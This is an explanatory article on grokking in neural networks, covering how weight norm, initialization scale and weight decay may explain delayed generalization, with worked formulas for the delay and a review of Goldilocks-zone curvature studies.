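# Weight norm and initialization scale as an explanation of grokking

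## Grokking, weight norm and weight decay: the background

Grokking is delayed generalization in neural network training. The network first learns to answer all of its training examples correctly while still failing on examples it has not seen. Much later, sometimes after hundreds of times as many steps as it needed to fit the training data, it starts to get the unseen examples right as well, with no change to the data or the training procedure. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described the effect in *Grokking* and named it after a verb from Robert Heinlein's science fiction that roughly means to understand something thoroughly.

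Training and test accuracy usually rise roughly together. A network that already makes no mistakes on its training data has little left to learn from it, so it is surprising that the network keeps changing, and even more surprising that it improves. One family of explanations focuses on the size of the network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training.

### Modular addition

Power and colleagues trained networks to fill in small tables of arithmetic and algebra. One of the simplest tasks is addition modulo a prime number p, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. With p = 97, the answer to 90 + 10 is 3. The table has p² entries, one for each pair (a, b). A random fraction of them forms the training set, and the rest form the test set (many papers write "validation set"), which is used only for checking. Each number enters the network as a separate symbol, so nothing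 in the input shows that 5 lies between 4 and 6. The network has to learn any ordering of the numbers from the training entries.

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training set. Each step computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change, and moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction, set by the learning rate η. A network has memorized when it fits the training set but does little or no better than guessing on the rest of the table.

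The best-known curve in the 2022 paper comes from a small transformer trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Its training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely moved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. In between, test loss rose for a long stretch before it fell. The delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network trains on. On another task, composing permutations of five objects, training fractions of around 25–30% were close to the smallest that worked, and in that range each further 1% cut in the training data added 40–50% to the median time to generalize. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rise together.

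Much of the later work uses a version of modular addition from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). They took p = 113, which gives 12,769 pairs, and trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of them, using the whole training set at every step. The network fitted its training data early and generalized after around 10,000 steps. They also found that the final network places the numbers on circles and adds them by rotation. Generalizing on this task therefore means that the network has gone from something closer to a lookup table to a rule for addition.

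Measuring the grokking delay requires accuracy thresholds. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, define the memorization time as the first step at which training accuracy reaches 99%, and the grokking time as the first step at which test accuracy reaches 90%. The grokking delay is the grokking time minus the memorization time. Other papers use thresholds of 95% or 99%, which makes little difference unless accuracy rises gradually.

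### Two loss functions

Grokking experiments use two different losses, and some arguments about the weight norm hold for one and fail for the other.

Squared error is the sum of the squared differences between the outputs and their targets, which are typically 1 for the right answer and 0 for every wrong one. A network with finite weights can bring it to exactly zero by matching every target. Overshooting a target adds as much to the loss as undershooting it by the same amount, so when the target is 1, an output of 2 is as bad as an output of 0.

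Cross-entropy treats the outputs as scores and turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum. The loss is minus the logarithm of the right answer's probability, which never reaches 1, so the loss never reaches zero. Suppose there are 113 possible answers and the right one scores 10 more than each of the others. The loss is ln(1 + 112e⁻¹⁰), about 0.005. Doubling all the scores increases the lead to 20 and reduces the loss to about 0.0000002, although the network's answers don't change. Once a network classifies its whole training set correctly, scaling up its scores therefore keeps reducing cross-entropy, which is not true of squared error, and in many architectures the easy way to scale up the scores is to increase the weights.

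The choice of loss function matters for any explanation of grokking in which the weights shrink after memorization. With squared error, the gradient of the training loss can vanish once the network fits the data, so that only weight decay changes the weights. The cross-entropy gradient never vanishes completely, so it always opposes the decay, if only weakly, by pushing the weights to grow. A theorem proved for one loss therefore doesn't extend to the other without further argument.

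### The weight norm and the initialization scale

The N weights of a network form a single vector, θ. The weight norm w is the Euclidean length of θ, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Each setting of the weights has a distance from the origin, w, and a direction. Two settings with the same norm can compute completely different functions.

Training starts from random weights, but their norm w varies little from one random start to another. If the N weights are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the squared norm is a sum of N independent terms that average σ² each, so w is close to σ√N, with a relative scatter of about 1/√(2N). The transformer of Power and colleagues had about 400,000 weights outside the part that encodes the input symbols. For that many draws with equal variance, the scatter is about 0.1%.

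Fort and Scherlis (2018), in *The Goldilocks zone*, explain this geometrically. The Gaussian density is highest at the origin and falls off as exp(−r²/2σ²), but the volume available at distance r grows as r^(N−1), and the product of the two has a sharp peak at r = σ√(N−1). Nearly all random starts therefore lie close to a thin spherical shell, so two runs with different random seeds start at almost the same norm, though in unrelated directions. In real networks each weight matrix has its own σ, chosen to suit its dimensions, so each matrix has its own shell, and the squared radii add up to the squared norm of the full set of weights. Luo, Gagné and colleagues (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, derive the same concentration for weights drawn uniformly from an interval, a common choice in practice.

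This makes the starting norm easy to control. Multiplying every initial weight by a factor α, the initialization scale, moves the network to a sphere with α times the radius without changing the direction of its weight vector. The standard initialization is α = 1.

Multiplying the weights by α also changes the size of the network's outputs. In a network of L layers with no additive constants (biases) and the ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero, each layer contributes one factor of α, so the output grows by α to the power L. With three layers, doubling the weights makes the outputs eight times as large. Raising α in such a network therefore changes the norm and the size of the outputs together, and an experimenter can't tell from the result alone which of them mattered. Other architectures contain normalization layers, which rescale the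 signals inside the network and can cancel much of the effect of larger weights on the output.

### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. For plain gradient descent on a loss ℓ the rule is

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇ℓ,

where ∇ℓ is the gradient and λ sets the strength of the decay. There is another way to keep weights small, which is to add a penalty λw²/2 to the loss. The gradient of the penalty is λθ, the step becomes θ − η(∇ℓ + λθ), and this is the same rule. (Some authors leave out the half. The gradient is then 2λθ and the weights shrink twice as fast for the same λ, a trap that Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, point out.)

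The equivalence does not hold for Adam, the training method that most grokking experiments build on. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so weights with large and small gradients move at comparable speeds. If the penalty is part of the loss, its gradient is divided too, and weights that usually have large gradients hardly decay. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) proves that no penalty coefficient reproduces weight decay for methods that rescale gradients unevenly in this way. The paper's remedy, AdamW, computes the Adam step from the loss without the penalty and shrinks the weights separately.

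The difference between the penalty and decoupled decay is largest after memorization, which is when it matters for grokking. With ∇ℓ close to zero, the penalty supplies almost all of the gradient that Adam uses, and dividing that gradient by its own typical size cancels λ. Each weight then moves toward zero by about η per step, whatever its size, whereas decoupled decay stays proportional to the weight. Formulas with exponential shrinkage at rate ηλ thus apply to AdamW and plain gradient descent, but not in general to Adam with a penalty. The theory of Luo and colleagues, for instance, treats the penalty version, so its λ isn't equivalent to the λ in an AdamW run.

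The meaning of λ also varies between sources. The 2017 paper multiplies the weights by 1 − λ at each step, while PyTorch's *AdamW* multiplies them by 1 − ηλ. Work on grokking usually follows the PyTorch convention.

If decoupled decay acts alone, the norm after n steps is (1 − ηλ)ⁿ times its starting value. It therefore halves in ln 2 / −ln(1 − ηλ) steps, or about 0.693/(ηλ) when ηλ is small. Nanda and colleagues used η = 0.001 and λ = 1, as did Power and colleagues in most of their runs. With these values, each step multiplies the weights by 0.999, and the norm halves in about 693 steps.

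That is strong decay compared with PyTorch's default of λ = 0.01. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives λ = 0.1 as typical for large language models. At the same learning rate, the halving time is about 69,000 steps for λ = 0.01 and about 6,900 for λ = 0.1.

The halving time of 693 steps describes only weight decay, which is one of at least two forces on the weights, so it does not predict the length of the delay. In the modular addition run of Nanda and colleagues, about 8,000 steps passed between the end of memorization and the sudden drop in test loss. Decay alone would have shrunk the weights about 3,000-fold in that time, and a network with weights that small could not still fit its training data. The gradient of the loss must have opposed the decay for much of that time.

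### The norm explanation and the evidence that bears on it

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, proposed that grokking happens because the weights are too large. A network with large weights can fit its training data in many ways, most of which do badly on the test set. Training quickly reaches one of these and then nearly stops, because the training loss and its gradient are close to zero. Weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights, while the network continues to fit the training data, until the norm reaches a critical value, w_c, where the settings that fit the training data also generalize. The delay is the time this shrinking takes. If decay acts alone from a starting norm w₀, it takes ln(w₀/w_c)/(ηλ) steps, so halving the weight decay λ doubles the delay. Liu and colleagues call this the LU mechanism, after the shapes of the training and test loss when plotted against the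 norm, and they place the generalizing networks in a "Goldilocks zone", a term from Fort and Scherlis.

The idea fits an observation in the first paper on grokking. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the amount of training data needed, compared with most of the other changes they tried. Decay toward the initial weights instead of toward zero also helped, but less, and they concluded that a preference for small weights accounts for only part of the benefit.

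Researchers have since tested the explanation in several ways, and the results are not equally strong evidence. Some experiments hold the weight norm at a series of values, train at each, and record the training and test losses. This maps where good solutions lie, but ordinary training may never pass through the mapped points. Proofs show what happens in simplified models under stated assumptions, often with vanishingly small weight decay. Other experiments raise α on a task that normally shows no delay, to test whether large weights can produce one. Even if they can, they may not be the cause when a network groks from a standard initialization.

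On modular addition with standard initialization, Liu and colleagues found that the weight norm first rises, peaks while the network is overfitting, and then drops below its starting value as the network generalizes. The weights therefore become too large during training, which complicates the simple explanation that they start out too large. The falling norm might also be a by-product of generalization, since a rule for addition may require a smaller norm than a memorized table. Testing whether the norm causes the delay in generalization requires an intervention, such as rescaling the weights after every step to keep the norm fixed and measuring how the delay changes.

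Grokking does not always require explicit weight decay. The division curve with a delay of nearly a million steps came from a run with Adam and no weight decay, a setting Power and colleagues chose to show how late generalization can begin. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking on modular addition without weight decay or some other regularization, meaning any method that discourages overfitting. The two sets of runs differed in task, network and batch size, so both findings can be true. Liu and colleagues allow for grokking without explicit decay by supposing that training itself can shrink the weights implicitly. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which delayed generalization also appeared under penalties that favor sparse weights (mostly zeros) or low-rank matrices, so the Euclidean norm is not the only quantity worth penalizing.

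## The norm explanation: training and test loss at each weight norm

A network's loss depends on all of its weights at once, so nobody can draw the full loss landscape of a network with ten thousand weights. Liu and colleagues collapse it to a curve over one number, the weight norm. For each norm w, they look for the setting of the weights that fits the training data best among all settings with that norm:

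θ*(w) = the θ that minimizes ℓ_train(θ), subject to ‖θ‖ = w.

The weights θ*(w) minimize the training loss among all weights of norm w. The reduced training loss at w is ℓ_train(θ*(w)), and the reduced test loss is ℓ_test(θ*(w)). Because θ*(w) is chosen using only the training data, other weights of norm w may have a lower test loss.

Computing these losses requires only a small change to ordinary training. The experimenter starts from random weights multiplied by α and minimizes the training loss without weight decay. After each optimizer step, the experimenter multiplies all the weights by a single factor that restores their starting norm, so only the direction of the weight vector changes during the run. At the end, the experimenter records the training and test losses, then repeats the run with another α.

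Liu and colleagues treat the end point of each run as θ*(w). In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2023, they add that this is generally untrue for non-convex losses, including those of neural networks, because a run can stop short of the best fit on its sphere. The definition of θ*(w) is also ambiguous at large norms, where many settings on the same sphere have zero training loss but different test losses. Which one the run reaches depends on the random start and the optimizer, and longer training would not remove this ambiguity.

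### Why an L and a U

A small weight norm limits how large a network's outputs can be. An L-layer ReLU network without biases is homogeneous, so multiplying all its weights by a positive constant c multiplies its outputs by c^L. Below some norm, no direction of the weights gives outputs large enough to match the targets. With cross-entropy, a small norm keeps all the scores close together, so the loss stays near the value for guessing. The reduced training loss is therefore high at small norms and falls as the norm grows, until the network can fit its data.

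From there on the curve is flat, which gives it an L shape after the steep fall. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by c and dividing the next layer's by c changes the norm but not the function the network computes, and a large enough c can reach any larger norm. Any network that fits the training data at norm w therefore has an equivalent at every larger norm, so the reduced training loss can't rise. Liu and colleagues do see the measured training loss rise again in some tasks at very large norms, which they attribute to trouble with the optimization.

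On the left, the reduced test loss is high because the network can't fit its training examples, and such a network rarely does well on others. The explanation of grokking depends on the rise on the right, which is supposed to come from the many solutions at large norms that fit the training data but generalize poorly.

Liu and colleagues support this rise partly with the shell of Fort and Scherlis and partly with a textbook result in statistics. Test error is often U-shaped in a model's capacity, because a model with too little capacity misses the pattern and one with too much also fits the noise. Large neural networks often break this rule when capacity means the number of parameters, because their test error can rise and then fall again as they grow, which researchers call double descent. Liu and colleagues answer that the U returns when capacity is measured by weight norm, though in the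 conference version they limit this claim to "at least for linear regression". They also describe the U shape of the test loss as "empirically common rather than provably universal".

Because scale can be exchanged between layers, a ReLU network that generalizes at norm w_c has exact copies at every larger norm, which generalize just as well. A high reduced test loss on the right side of the U therefore means that training from a random start on that sphere usually finds a solution that generalizes worse, even though good ones exist there. The U depends as much on the training procedure as on the weights, and a different optimizer could in principle flatten it.

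### What the two curves predict

Liu and colleagues derive how a training run behaves from its starting weight norm and weight decay. At weight norms above w_c, the training loss is about zero but the test loss is high, and this mismatch is the core of the LU mechanism.

If training starts at a weight norm below w_c, the training loss is high, so its gradient is strong and can push the norm up. The network first fits the training data near w_c, where the test loss is also low, so training and test accuracy rise together regardless of weight decay. This fails if the initial norm is so small that it hampers optimization.

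A network that starts above w_c memorizes quickly. Without weight decay or anything else that reduces the norm, its norm then stays above w_c and it never generalizes. Small weight decay slowly lowers the norm along the flat part of the L-shaped training loss curve until it nears w_c, which produces grokking. Large weight decay brings the norm down to w_c in far fewer steps, so the delay before generalization is short. Too much weight decay shrinks the weights to zero, and the network computes nothing useful.

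According to Liu and colleagues, standard initialization usually puts a network at or below w_c, which would explain why few people had noticed grokking in everyday machine learning. But networks trained on modular addition grok even with standard initialization, so for arithmetic they need a further argument about how the network represents the numbers.

In the preprint's abstract, Liu and colleagues call the mismatch between training and test loss "the cause for grokking". In the conference abstract they call it "a cause", but they keep the stronger wording in the main text.

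### The waiting time

The length of the delay follows from the weight decay rule. If ∇ℓ is zero once the network fits its training data, the norm after n steps is (1 − ηλ)ⁿw₀. Setting this equal to w_c and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(w₀/w_c) / −ln(1 − ηλ) ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/(ηλ).

The approximation is very good for realistic settings, with an error of about 0.05% at ηλ = 0.001. Liu and colleagues write the formula without η, as ln(w₀/w_c)/λ, because they treat training as a continuous process. Counting in steps under the PyTorch convention gives ln(w₀/w_c)/(ηλ). Some later papers use the squared norm V, which shrinks twice as fast. Their formula, ln(V₀/V_c)/(2ηλ), gives the same number of steps because ln(V₀/V_c) is also twice ln(w₀/w_c).

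The number of steps needed to reach the critical norm grows only logarithmically with the starting norm, but it is inversely proportional to the weight decay λ. A network that starts at twice the critical norm takes ln 2/(ηλ) steps. Starting at four times the critical norm doubles that number, and starting at eight times triples it.

The derivation assumes that the training gradient is negligible, that weight decay is the only regularizer, and that there is a single fixed w_c. None of these assumptions holds exactly.

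If the gradient were exactly zero, weight decay would shrink the weight vector without changing its direction. In a homogeneous network, this scales all the scores down by the same factor, so the highest score stays highest and no answer changes. Generalization requires the vector to change direction, and after memorization only the training gradient can make it do so. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports a turn of about 48° in transformers trained on addition modulo 97. The formula can still hold despite this turn, because it only requires that the gradient add little to the inward or outward motion. But under squared error, once shrinking takes the outputs of a homogeneous network below their targets, the gradient pushes the weights outward again. For plain gradient descent on such a network, the formula therefore gives something closer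 to the shortest possible delay than to the expected one.

Truong and colleagues state the small-gradient condition formally and prove the rate for plain gradient descent with weight decay. At memorization they measured a gradient of size 0.05, while weight decay was moving the weights by about 0.1 per step. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by η before using it, so weight decay has a much larger effect than the gradient. AdamW rescales the gradient, so even a tiny one can produce a full-sized step. The condition then fails, and the norm shrinks more slowly than the formula assumes. In their runs the measured rate was about 0.24 times the theoretical rate for a one-layer transformer and 0.21 times for a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network of fully connected layers. They could not derive these factors from Adam's settings, so predicting the rate for a new architecture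 requires a calibration run.

The delay formula assumes that weight decay is the only regularizer, but other influences can shorten the delay or make it infinite. If the training procedure itself favors small weights, the norm falls faster than it would from weight decay alone. When each step uses a random batch of examples, errors in the gradient keep perturbing the weights, and the squared norm settles at a floor instead of shrinking to zero. In their earlier paper on the norm-separation delay law, Truong and colleagues say this floor is proportional to η/λ. If a network's critical norm lies below the floor, the network would never reach that norm, although the formula still gives a finite time.

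The norm at which a network generalizes may depend on the weight decay rather than being fixed. The account of Liu and colleagues gives a reason to expect this. They add weight decay as a penalty proportional to λα², which makes the norm shrink along the flat part of the L-shaped training loss curve. The norm stops shrinking on the steep part, where the training loss rises as fast as the penalty falls, and stronger decay moves that point to a smaller norm.

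The measurements in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* fit this expectation. For modular addition, Truong and colleagues found norms at grokking of about 49, 55 and 63 for λ = 3, 1 and 0.3. If a network's norm starts falling from 110, for example, the formula with a fixed w_c predicts that reducing λ from 3 to 0.3 makes the wait 10 times as long. With the measured values of w_c, the wait is only about 6.9 times as long, because the norm has less far to fall when λ is smaller.

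### The teacher-student experiment

Liu and colleagues first tried the idea on a synthetic problem. A "teacher" network with random weights defines the correct outputs, and a "student" network with the same architecture learns to reproduce them. Both are MLPs with 5 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units, 5 outputs and the tanh activation, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. The inputs are random Gaussian vectors, 100 for training and 100 for testing. The student has 11,205 weights and biases but only 500 output values to match (5 for each training example), so it can fit the data in many different ways.

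As expected, the reduced training loss fell until α reached about 1 and stayed near zero at larger α, while the reduced test loss fell to a minimum near α = 1 and then rose.

The experiment's design partly determines the position of that minimum. The teacher has the standard initialization, so its weights are a perfect solution whose norm is within about 1% of the student's norm at α = 1. A real task has no teacher, so w_c has to be measured.

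The landscape gives the best fit that a run found at each norm while the norm was held constant. It can't show what happens in ordinary training, where a network under weight decay passes through a range of norms and carries its weights from one to the next. The two agree only if the direction of the weights adjusts much faster than the norm changes, so that the network is always where a fixed-norm run would have ended. Liu and colleagues state this assumption in an appendix about arithmetic tasks and admit that the real path may deviate from the one it implies. The assumption is hardest to justify on the flat part of the L, where the gradient that should adjust the direction is nearly zero and many directions fit equally well.

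Liu and colleagues therefore also trained students normally, with the norm free to change. They used Adam with η = 0.0003 for 100,000 steps, starting from a small initialization (α = 0.5) and a large one (α = 2), with λ = 0, 0.03 or 1. The task's outputs are continuous, so accuracy has no natural definition, and they counted an example as correct when its prediction error was below 0.01. With this cutoff, a smooth fall in error can look like a sudden jump in accuracy.

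For this network the standard initialization gives a norm of about 8.7, and α = 2 doubles it to about 17.4. If we take the bottom of the U, α = 1, as the critical norm, the formula gives ln 2/(ηλ) steps to reach it from α = 2. The table compares the formula's predictions with the reported results.

| Start | Weight decay λ | Prediction | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 0, 0.03 or 1 | no delay | fast generalization in every case |
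| α = 2 | 0 | no generalization | no generalization |
| α = 2 | 0.03 | about 77,000 steps | slow generalization (grokking) |
| α = 2 | 1 | about 2,300 steps | faster generalization |

The results follow the predicted order, and 77,000 steps fits within the length of the run. Liu and colleagues report the timing of individual runs as curves rather than numbers, so the comparison is a better test of the pattern than of the exact step counts. They also trained students from α = 2 with a finer series of λ values between 0.03 and 1. The time to reach 95% training accuracy didn't depend on λ, while the time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to it. This is good evidence that, from a large start, weight decay determines how quickly students generalize and has little effect on memorization.

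The step counts assume decoupled weight decay, but Liu and colleagues say only that they used Adam for this experiment. If they instead added the decay to the loss as a penalty, Adam would have largely cancelled the effect of λ after memorization, and halving typical weights of this network would have taken a few hundred steps regardless of λ. The inverse proportionality they report fits decoupled decay much better.

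Truong and colleagues found that an MLP's weights shrank under AdamW at 0.21 of the theoretical rate. At that rate, the student with λ = 0.03 would need about 370,000 steps to get from α = 2 to α = 1, and in 100,000 steps it would only reach about α = 1.66. Yet it generalized within the run. Either this small network shrank faster than the ones trained on modular arithmetic, or its test accuracy recovered well before the norm reached the bottom of the U. If the accuracy recovered that early, w_c is closer to the outer edge of a broad zone than to a single radius, and the formula with α = 1 overstates how far the weights have to shrink.

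A waiting time proportional to 1/(ηλ) is also not unique to the LU mechanism. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L2 regularization*, had already found that networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent take about c/(ηλ) steps to reach their best test accuracy, where c depends on the data and the architecture. Liu and colleagues call the similarity striking, but any process that runs at the rate of weight decay will produce the same proportionality, whether or not the network has to cross a critical norm. Only the numerator of their formula, ln(w₀/w_c), is specific to their account, and testing it requires varying the starting norm or measuring the norm at which generalization happens, rather than varying λ alone.

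## The Goldilocks zone: what was measured and what was inferred

Liu and colleagues took their idea of a shell of generalizing networks in weight space from Fort and Scherlis, who were studying where to start training before anyone had described grokking. Fort and Scherlis mostly measured the curvature of the loss at random, untrained weights, so a claim about trained networks needs further evidence.

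### Curvature at random weights

The loss can curve upward or downward along any direction in weight space. The Hessian H, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, gives the curvature in every direction. For a network with 100,000 weights, H has 10 billion entries, so Fort and Scherlis computed only part of it. They picked a random point at distance r from the origin, chose a random plane with a few dimensions through that point, and computed the Hessian of the loss restricted to that plane. They repeated this for different values of r.

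They summarized each Hessian by the ratio Tr(H)/‖H‖. The trace, Tr(H), is the sum of the eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along the matrix's principal directions. ‖H‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The ratio is zero if positive and negative eigenvalues cancel, 1 if a single positive eigenvalue dominates, and √D, its maximum, if all D eigenvalues are equal and positive.

The ratio Tr(H)/‖H‖ describes the curvature in a randomly chosen direction. Over random directions in a space of D dimensions, the curvature has a mean of Tr(H)/D and a standard deviation of √2‖H‖/D, so the mean is Tr(H)/(√2‖H‖) standard deviations above zero. Near the standard initialization, Fort and Scherlis found that the square of the ratio was about 40. The ratio was therefore about 6.3 and the mean curvature about 4.5 standard deviations above zero, so the loss curves upward in almost every random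 direction. The point is still not a local minimum, because only a slim majority of the eigenvalues were positive. The curvature in a random direction is almost always positive despite the negative eigenvalues because it averages over all the eigenvalues and so varies far less than they do.

For fully connected ReLU networks trained on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), the ratio peaked at the radius where Xavier initialization, a standard scheme, places the weights. The peak appeared at every width and depth tested. It was weaker with the tanh activation, and the curve had a different shape for convolutional networks. Fort and Scherlis named the thick shell around the peak the Goldilocks zone.

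Most of this positive curvature comes from the loss growing with distance from the origin. At small radii the loss stays near its value for guessing, ln 10 ≈ 2.3 for ten classes. The scores of an L-layer ReLU network grow as r^L. A random network gets most examples wrong, so at large radii, where it is confident, the average loss also grows as r^L. A straight line that touches a sphere around the origin at one point moves to larger radii in both directions. The loss therefore tends to rise both ways, and the point looks like a valley even if the sphere has no valley there. Fort and Scherlis show that the hills and valleys on the sphere itself cancel out in the average trace, leaving only this radial effect.

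The inner edge of the zone is thus roughly the radius at which the scores become large enough to affect the loss. At the outer edge, ‖H‖ starts to grow faster than the trace, and Fort and Scherlis could not fully explain why.

### Training on planes and spheres

Fort and Scherlis also trained networks whose weights could move only within a random low-dimensional plane through the starting point or, in other runs, only on a random low-dimensional sphere around the origin. On planes, accuracy on held-out images was good when the starting radius was at or below the Xavier radius and dropped sharply at larger radii. On spheres, it was good only near the Xavier radius.

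The difference comes from geometry. In a space with so many dimensions, a random plane is almost perpendicular to the line from the origin to the starting point. Weights that start at distance r and move a distance s within the plane end up at distance √(r² + s²), which is never less than r. If the zone has radius R, a run that starts at R/2 can reach it by moving about 0.87R, but one that starts at 2R never reaches it because it can't get closer to the origin. On a sphere the radius can't change, so a run that starts on either side of the zone stays there.

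In unrestricted training, networks that started below the zone moved outward into it. Among networks that started at the Xavier radius, those with more positive curvature or a lower initial loss tended to reach a given accuracy on MNIST sooner.

### From starting points to solutions

Liu and colleagues cite Fort and Scherlis for the existence of a shell "where generalization is better than outside this zone", but Fort and Scherlis claimed less. They found no correlation between the curvature ratio and accuracy, and concluded that a high ratio marks a good place to start training rather than a good place to finish. They only hypothesized that the zone also contains unusually many good final points.

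The curvature measurements were made on untrained networks, so they are not evidence about generalization. The faster training from high-curvature starts is a result about speed. The experiment on spheres is more relevant, because it fixes the norm of the trained network and measures accuracy on unseen images. However, a network whose weights can move in only a few dimensions may be unable to fit its training set, and then it will do badly on unseen images too. The experiment would help explain grokking only if the networks outside the shell fit the training data perfectly and still did badly on unseen images.

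The outward drift shows where some trained networks end up, but those networks start below the zone. A network whose weights are too small has to enlarge them to fit the data, whether or not it then generalizes well. The norm explanation of grokking requires the weight norm to shrink toward the zone from above.

The direct evidence for a shell of generalizing solutions therefore comes from the fixed-norm runs of Liu and colleagues. In these runs the optimizer could change the direction of the weights freely, so it could still fit the training data at large norms. On MNIST they found that the range of norms with low test error widens as the training set grows, so the shell's width depends on the data as well as the network.

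Later papers mostly use the name in the newer sense. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) attributes to Liu and colleagues the view that generalization needs a norm within a narrow "Goldilocks Zone". *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes their account as convergence of the norm toward the zone of Fort and Scherlis. It contrasts this with the reverse causal order proposed by Varma and colleagues (2023), in which the optimizer first finds an efficient solution that generalizes, and weight decay can then reduce the norm without harming accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) used the name in a third, unrelated sense, for a range of training settings in which networks learn useful representations. Networks that grok are inside that zone from the start.

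### The same training path at any norm

Vysogorets, Dawid and Kempe (2024), in *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization*, showed that even the original zone of high curvature has no fixed radius. Their argument concerns homogeneous networks and uses the softmax temperature T, which divides all the scores before they become probabilities in the cross-entropy loss and is normally 1.

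Multiply all the weights of an L-layer homogeneous network by α, so that θ′ = αθ. The scores grow by a factor of α^L. Setting T = α^L divides them by the same factor, so the probabilities and the loss are what they were before:

ℓ′(θ′) = ℓ(θ′/α).

By the chain rule, ∇ℓ′(θ′) = ∇ℓ(θ)/α. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η′ then gives

θ′ − η′∇ℓ′(θ′) = α[θ − (η′/α²)∇ℓ(θ)].

With η′ = α²η, the bracket equals the original network's weights after its next step. The enlarged network's weights therefore remain α times the original's after every step, and the two networks always make the same predictions. Differentiating once more gives H′ = H/α². The trace and ‖H‖ shrink by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. A starting point at any distance from the origin can therefore be in the Goldilocks zone if the temperature is right.

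For example, a two-layer network has one input, x = 1, one hidden ReLU unit, and weights a = 1 and b = 2. The right answer gets a score of abx = 2, and the only wrong answer has a fixed score of 0. With α = 3 and L = 2, the temperature must be 9 and the learning rate must be 9 times as large.

| | Original | Weights tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (a, b) | (1, 2) | (3, 6) |
| Weight norm | 2.24 | 6.71 |
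| Score of the right answer | 2 | 18 |
| Temperature | 1 | 9 |
| Score after division | 2 | 2 |
| Loss | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Gradient | (−0.238, −0.119) | (−0.0795, −0.0397) |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weights after one step | (1.0238, 2.0119) | (3.0715, 6.0358) |

The last pair of weights in the right-hand column is three times the pair on the left. If the temperature had stayed at 1, the score of 18 would have given the enlarged network's answer a probability of almost 1. Its gradient would have been more than a million times smaller than the original's, and training on this example would have almost stopped.

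Vysogorets and colleagues work without weight decay, but the algebra extends to it. Decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, and this factor stays the same if η is multiplied by α² and λ is divided by α². So if a homogeneous network groks under plain gradient descent, it has an exact copy at three times the norm that memorizes and groks at the same steps. The copy's critical norm is also three times as large. For such networks, a critical norm therefore means little unless the temperature is also reported.

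### Curvature and trainability

At the ordinary temperature, the zone sits in a particular range of norms, and Vysogorets and colleagues explain both edges. They split the Hessian into a part G, which produces the excess of positive curvature, and a remainder whose eigenvalues cluster around zero. Above the zone, the softmax gives nearly all the probability to one class, and G vanishes. Below the zone, both parts shrink, but scaling the weights of an L-layer network by α shrinks G by an extra factor of α^L. In a three-layer network at α = 0.1, G becomes 1,000 times smaller relative to the remainder.

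They then tested whether networks train well inside the zone and badly outside it. They kept T = 1, used plain gradient descent for 20,000 passes through the data, and adjusted the learning rate so that the first updates were proportional to the weights. The zone was a poor guide to which networks trained well. On CIFAR-10, the zone for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, ran from α = 1 to α = 18, but the network did no better than chance at any learning rate once α exceeded 1.8. Networks that started well below the zone often trained normally. Their weights grew until the predictions were no longer uniform, which brought them into the zone, and the runs failed only if the learning rate was too high.

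One result comes closer to grokking. When LeNet-300-100, a fully connected network, was trained from a large initialization to classify pictures of clothes from the FashionMNIST dataset, it fitted the training set perfectly, but its test accuracy stalled at 75%, which was 10% lower than from the standard initialization. The norm explanation predicts this kind of failure when weights are large and nothing shrinks them. Still, 75% is far above the near-chance test accuracy of a network that has only memorized modular addition.

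*Revisiting the Goldilocks Zone in Inhomogeneous Networks* extends the comparison to networks with biases or with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. In these networks, changing the temperature is no longer equivalent to rescaling the weights. A zone still appeared with both methods, and according to the abstract it coincided with better training. But a poster on the same work reports no strong alignment, with poor training possible inside the zone and good training possible outside it. The mismatch was clearer with layer normalization, where curvature was low or even negative while training remained stable.

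### What a preferred norm can mean

Suppose the architecture, temperature and loss are fixed, and the loss is cross-entropy. Scaling a homogeneous network's weights up or down doesn't change any of its answers, so the norm alone doesn't affect test accuracy. It does affect how confident the answers are, and therefore how much gradient is left to train on. A norm can then be "preferred" only because training at that output scale leads to better weight directions, or reaches them sooner.

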